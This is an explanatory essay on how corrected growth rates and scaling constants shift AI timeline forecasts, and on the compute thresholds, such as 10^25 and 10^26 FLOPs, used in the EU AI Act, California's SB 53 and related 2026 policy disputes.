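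The formula gives a rough estimate of how the correction changes the date. Astral Codex Ten puts the required growth at twelve orders of magnitude, or 39.9 doublings. Starting in 2020, the original rate of 3.6-fold a year reaches that by about 2042, and the corrected rate of 10.7-fold reaches it by about 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033. Cotra's median was later than 2042, probably because she expected spending growth to slow, which the formula leaves out. When Crox recomputed Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which lets AI speed up its own development, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

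Cotra's errors in the compute requirement affected her forecast much less than her errors in the growth rates. Her highest and lowest biological comparisons roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The growth rate errors all made progress look slower, and they compounded every year.

Anthropic's recent disclosure points to another case where errors cancel. Estimates of algorithmic progress start from a model's capability and remove the part due to training compute. If outsiders overestimated that compute fourfold, they therefore underestimated the contribution of algorithms by the same factor, and the product of the two is still right. The split matters only to someone who expects compute and algorithms to grow at different rates from now on.

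### The 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Only two of her many reasons were corrected measurements. One was that she had underestimated the computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her growth rates, that correction moves the date by less than two years.

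The other was the Chinchilla result. Her report had used Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the data a model needs grows as N^0.8, where N is its number of parameters, and she replaced this with growth in proportion to N. A model 100 times larger then needs 2.5 times as much data as she had assumed, which moves her forecast about eight months later. The date moves later because she had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. A forecaster who fixed the loss instead would get an earlier date, since models trained by the Chinchilla rule reach a given loss with less compute.

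Most of the ten-year shift came from changes in Cotra's judgement. She had required a transformative system to do almost everything a remote worker can do, and now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough. She also became more confident that developers could train such a system on short tasks, and she gave some weight to benchmark progress that had been faster than forecasters expected. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, the input that turned out to matter most, when Hernandez and Brown had measured a doubling time of 16 months.

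### One refit and ten years

The clearest case of a corrected figure changing a forecast is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates when a language model could write scientific papers that a judge cannot tell from human ones. The closer a model's loss is to the lowest achievable loss, the more text the judge must read to tell that a machine wrote it. The method uses the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute would bring the loss close enough to that minimum, then adds projections of algorithms, investment and hardware.

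Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* ran Epoch AI's code with the 2022 constants and then with the refitted ones, changing nothing else. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOPs.

A small change in the exponent has this effect because the forecast extends the formula so far. The gap above the lowest loss shrinks with compute as C^−0.155 under the 2022 constants and as C^−0.178 under the refitted ones. Making the gap 100 times smaller therefore takes 10^12.9 times as much compute with the first exponent and 10^11.2 times as much with the second. This difference of 1.7 orders of magnitude is close to the two orders that Convergence Analysis found.

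Two orders of magnitude is 6.6 doublings, which would take three years at the rates in the worked example. Here it took ten years, presumably because Epoch AI projects that growth in spending and algorithmic progress will slow in later decades. The same correction to the compute requirement therefore moves a distant date more than a near one.

Other inputs to the Direct Approach are not based on measurements and affect the forecast even more, so a forecaster could correct every scaling constant and still be wrong by decades. The interactive version of the model had a median of 2033. When Convergence Analysis assumed that human judges need only two to five times as much text as a perfect judge, the median became 2076. Requiring the imitation to hold up over ten times as much text moved it to 2057.

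### When the text runs out

Forecasts of when developers will run out of training text depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) replaced these with a single forecast that the largest training runs would use all suitable public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

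Much of the change came from new experiments by other researchers. Some found that carefully filtered web pages train better models than curated collections, so developers were no longer limited to a small supply of high-quality text. Others showed that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, that 10–40% of it is good enough for training, and that training on the usable part repeatedly can increase the effective supply up to fivefold.

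For demand, they averaged two projections. One continues the historical growth in training text, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from projected training compute C and applies the Chinchilla ratio:

D = √(20C / 6)

At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, this gives 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, about equal to the projected supply.

The amount of text needed for training grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so errors in that ratio have little effect on when text runs out. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and Villalobos and colleagues found that this brings the date forward by only a year. At Meta's ratio of 41, text would run out about five months sooner, and at a ratio of 10, about five months later.

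Under the older rule from Kaplan and colleagues, there would be no shortage of text. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs would need only 3 to 4 trillion tokens, less than Meta used for Llama 3, and demand would not reach 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens without about 100 million times more compute. The worry about running out of text therefore came from the 2022 correction, and later disputes over the exact ratio have moved the projected date by months.

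The supply estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but at growth of 2.4-fold a year the two ends are only 2.6 years apart. Using private messages and closed platforms as well would add about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to turn to synthetic data and get more out of each token, so they did not forecast an end to progress in 2028.

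### From AI 2027 to the 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The table shows their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The first three rows are from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the last applies the shift of about 18 months reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

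| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected its model. A much larger revision followed in December, when the group replaced the model. The old one, with its inputs at their median values, had predicted a "superhuman coder" (an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, in many fast copies) in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year difference:

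| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the growth in task length | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments use | about 1 year |

Only a small part of this change came from a corrected measurement. About 0.6 years came from AI models progressing more slowly than expected on tasks they complete 80% of the time. A programming bug explains some of the two-year delay in the first row. The rest came from changes to how the forecasting model works, such as the assumption that better algorithms get harder to find.

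News reports made the revision look larger than it was. According to AI Futures Project, *The Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median. The group set the scenario in 2027 because it thought that was the most likely single year. A median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, and it falls later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

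In April 2026 Kokotajlo reversed direction and moved his median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months, down from 5.5. He also lowered the task length he thought an AI would need to complete with 80% success to reach the milestone, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

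On a steady exponential trend, the faster doubling time shortens a four-year wait by about 13 months. The lower requirement removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which shortens it by another six months. The total of 19 months is close to the actual shift, so roughly two-thirds of the shift came from the measured rate and one-third from the judgement that the requirement was lower. The match is partly luck, because the group's model lets the trend accelerate. The measured rate changed both because METR revised its test and because it had results from new models.

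Forecasts are sometimes revised only because new models come out. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treated timelines under three years as about half as likely as before. It calculated that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years, or 8.6 doublings, if task length doubled every 170 days. At the 89-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026 for recent models, the same 8.6 doublings would take 2.1 years.

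By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had stopped relying on task length alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which gives log₂(19) × 5, or about 21 months. All three methods gave him similar dates, and his timeline became slightly shorter.

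The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. The present uplift is especially uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR warned was probably too low. The wait is 13 months with an uplift of 4 and 33 months with an uplift of 1.2. The update also changed what the group was forecasting, because its dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

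### Whether such forecasts deserve weight

Critics object that a detailed model can hide its dependence on a few guesses. The blogger nostalgebraist made this argument about Cotra's report, citing algorithmic progress, the part she said she had spent least time on, as one weak point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds the same weakness in the AI Futures Project's model. Changing one of that model's 33 inputs, which sets whether each doubling of task length gets easier, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Past data cannot settle this input's value, since several curves fit METR's measurements equally well.

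Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the whole method was unsound because some new approach would overtake the trends. Astral Codex Ten reports no such shift so far, but gives him credit for also arguing that people would find a faster route if the current one were going to take until the 2050s.

Defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that forecasts based on computing power have a good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. But AGI has not arrived, so this counts as a success only for someone who already expects it soon. Crox's result of 2030 has the same problem, because agreement with current opinion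 is not an independent test. Anyone can check the growth rates, though, and Cotra's were too low by a factor of three a year.

The best answer to that criticism is that errors in a forecast are no reason to expect a later date. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast, and when Crox put later data into Davidson's version of it, the date moved 13 years earlier. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research found that Cotra had entered single values for the growth rates instead of ranges, which made the forecast too confident. Because she had published every input, others could find the wrong one and replace it, which isn't possible when a forecast rests on intuition.

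Some of the disagreement is about whether benchmarks are a good guide to AGI, not about growth rates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI for this reason, and gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example.

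## Compute thresholds in law and the estimates behind them

Some laws set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOPs, and training a model with more than that brings duties such as publishing a safety report. A forecaster can quickly replace a bad growth rate, but changing a legal threshold takes a regulator's decision or a new bill.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, and therefore whether a law will apply. Auditors can check the total afterwards, and the unit is the same at every company. Scaling laws linked compute to capability, because more compute meant a lower loss and models with a lower loss generally did better on tests. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, says compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then took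 90–99% of all training compute.

The choice of a compute threshold doesn't depend on the exact exponents, because the threshold applies to total compute, however it is split between model size and text. It does assume that the compute needed for a dangerous ability stays about the same between updates of the law, that a FLOP adds about as much in one stage of training as in another, and that someone outside the company can verify the total. Since then, algorithms have become several times more efficient, reinforcement learning has made FLOPs in different stages unequal, and outside estimates for Claude models have turned out too high.

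### The figures and the power to change them

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Two months later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for the AI Act. The largest notable model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to the data that Kumar and Manning (2025) used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The American threshold was about twice Gemini Ultra's training compute, and the European threshold was about a fifth of it.

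Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer can argue against this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million. Later amendments brought New York's law closer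 to California's.

| Text | Threshold | Who can change it | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Commerce Department | None before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (export controls), January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Bureau of Industry and Security | None before the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission | Still 10²⁵ when the duties began in August 2025 |
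| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, on yearly advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

California considered stronger ways to update the threshold. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency revise the bill's definition every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary. SB 53 at first let the attorney general adjust its scope, but amendments replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The department can only recommend changes in the report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register entry for the report, listed no filing as of August 2026.

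Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is hard to verify while companies keep their totals secret.

### How many models would pass

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold.

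| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast starts with the compute used for all AI work and assumes that it grows 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a choice the paper describes as subjective. The forecast assigns 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large together used 8 to 13 times as much compute. It assumes that the largest run each year uses between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute.

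If models ten times as large take exactly ten times the compute, these assumptions reduce to a short formula for the number of models, n, that pass a threshold T in one year:

n = ln(M/T) / s

M is the compute of the largest run, and s is its share of the year's training compute. The logarithm appears because each equal step in model size gets the same amount of compute, and the number of models it can train is inversely proportional to their size.

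With s at 16%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 14 to 16. Starting from the 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOPs used for notable models in 2023, the formula gives 82 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, close to their 81. The table shows how the results change with the growth rate.

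| Growth in compute a year | New models above 10²⁶, 2025–2028 | New models above 10²⁵, 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4× | 66 | 124 |
| 4.1× | 82 | 140 |
| 6.3× | 120 | 179 |

The growth rate matters less here than in most forecasts because it acts through a logarithm, but it has risen since 2025. The 3.4-fold estimate assumed that the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch AI has since measured 2.6-fold growth for the year to mid-2026. With that figure and the same weights, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and about 90 models pass 10²⁶.

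Anthropic's disclosure has the opposite effect. If every training run used a quarter of the compute outsiders estimated, as Nesov concluded for Claude Opus 4.x, about nine fewer models a year would pass either threshold. For 2026, the formula's count would fall from 17 to 8 at 10²⁶ and from 32 to 23 at 10²⁵. The count at a threshold closer to the frontier is therefore proportionally more sensitive to errors in the estimates.

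These counts differ from the number of models a law would cover. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the forecast is probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. On the other hand, the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and it's unclear whether its rules for general-purpose models cover image and video generators. Companies that modify someone else's model may also take on legal duties.

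A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would keep the number of models covered each year fairly steady. But developers would have to know their competitors' training compute to find out whether the law applied to them.

### The 2026 dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. In June 2026 it published a policy framework that would let governments block risky models, as reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). That month it also began recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers' models.

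By October a draft federal bill from Anthropic that used 10²⁵ to define the frontier was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on X, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

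In November Anthropic's chief executive again argued for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Sacks replied on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs was about 100 times lower than the 10²⁷ FLOPs of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that small developers would find it harder than Anthropic to absorb the costs.

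On 4 December, McCandlish published the figure for Anthropic's 2026 models and argued for the lower threshold. He wrote that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, outside the regulations. ifeng's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, adds that he expected a 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

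Sacks's factor of 100 is plausible for the very largest runs, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is already 50 times the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. But the factor is too high for the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is less than ten times the threshold.

His concern about startups has some basis. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed, 10²⁵ FLOPs cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But lawmakers can protect startups with a revenue test such as California's, without raising the compute threshold.

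The two sides also want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to catch a given level of dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve. If the compute needed for a fixed result falls 2.8-fold to sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets 15 to 27 months of progress. The 10²⁶ figure was already 31 months old in June 2026, so on those estimates Anthropic's proposal was no stricter about capability than the 2023 order had been when it was new. A threshold meant to catch only the leading developers has to rise, by about fivefold a year at the recent growth rate of frontier training runs.

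According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's yearly advice should keep SB 53 focused on developers "who are themselves at the frontier". But in SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature warns that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

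On 7 December, 25 days before the department's first report was due, California legislators introduced AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10²⁵ and place outside evaluators inside companies.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

Epoch AI's main objection is that developers now get capability from sources that a total of pretraining and post-training compute omits or measures poorly. Better pretraining methods alone would not be a serious problem, since a regulator could lower the threshold periodically.

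Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a large gain in capability from little extra training compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI guesses that o1 started from GPT-4o and needed less than 10% more training compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. There is firmer evidence from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

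Distillation can keep a model's official compute total low, because most rules ignore the teacher's compute. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The EU includes such compute in a model's total, but the 2023 US order did not. Neither includes the compute for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

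After release, tools such as web search and a coding environment, or more compute for each answer, can further improve a model's capabilities without changing its total training compute.

Smaller compute totals also weaken proposals for international agreements. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that assumes countries can safely publish better algorithms as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200. If 10²⁵ FLOPs is enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors have many more sites to find.

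Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind, which is subject to these laws, still consider compute thresholds useful. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. If so, a threshold can identify which models to examine more closely, even though it doesn't measure how dangerous each one is.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but it favours a low one. Making developers test some harmless models is better than letting dangerous models below the threshold escape scrutiny. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, judging by its reported cost, so it would have exceeded a threshold of 10²⁵ but not one of 10²⁶. The EU's presumption suits a low threshold because developers can contest it.

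### Other triggers and what they would have to measure

| Trigger | When a developer knows | What someone must measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | After training | Performance on sound, unseen tasks | Faulty or leaked questions, too few hard tasks |
| Spending | When it sets a budget | Cost under agreed accounting rules | Each dollar buys more compute over time |
| Company size | At any time | Revenue, staff or investment | Says little about the model |
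| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Loss on a shared, hidden text | Misses reinforcement learning |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but they are also the hardest to do reliably. A law that applied at a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would have exempted GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and covered it in June, after Epoch AI corrected errors in the tier's problems. Regulators would also need proof that a developer had tried to get the model's best performance, since a low score would exempt the developer from legal duties.

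Spending is easier to audit. At the H100 price and speed used above, New York's original threshold of $100 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the law's two conditions were close to each other. But if computing power per dollar keeps growing at recent rates, the same sum would buy ten times as much compute after six to eight years. Better methods would also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a fixed spending threshold would miss more and more dangerous models. The law would also have to specify whether the cost includes experiments and failed runs, which Anthropic did not specify for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

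Company-level triggers need almost no machine learning measurements. An initiative filed with the California Attorney General, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists as triggers a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, and more than 500 AI staff. It also includes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, which a commission could adjust, and a separate test of capability. Epoch AI notes that rules for whole organisations avoid arguments over which compute counts. Such rules would miss a small company with a dangerous model, a case that SB 53's findings leave to future legislation.

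Some proposals would regulate how companies use AI in their own research. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announces recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human input. SB 27 would limit the share of compute that a developer can spend on AI research. To enforce that limit, regulators would have to see how a company divides its chips among research, training and customers, which no outside estimate covers. McCandlish wants rules to consider how much AI speeds up research. The existing estimates of that speedup, from Anthropic's staff and from METR, differ more than threefold, which is too much for a legal limit.

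Researchers can measure a model's loss before its training is complete, and Kaplan notes that they can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. To use loss as a legal limit, regulators would have to keep a common text out of every developer's training data, measure each model's error per character on that text, and add a separate test for reinforcement learning.
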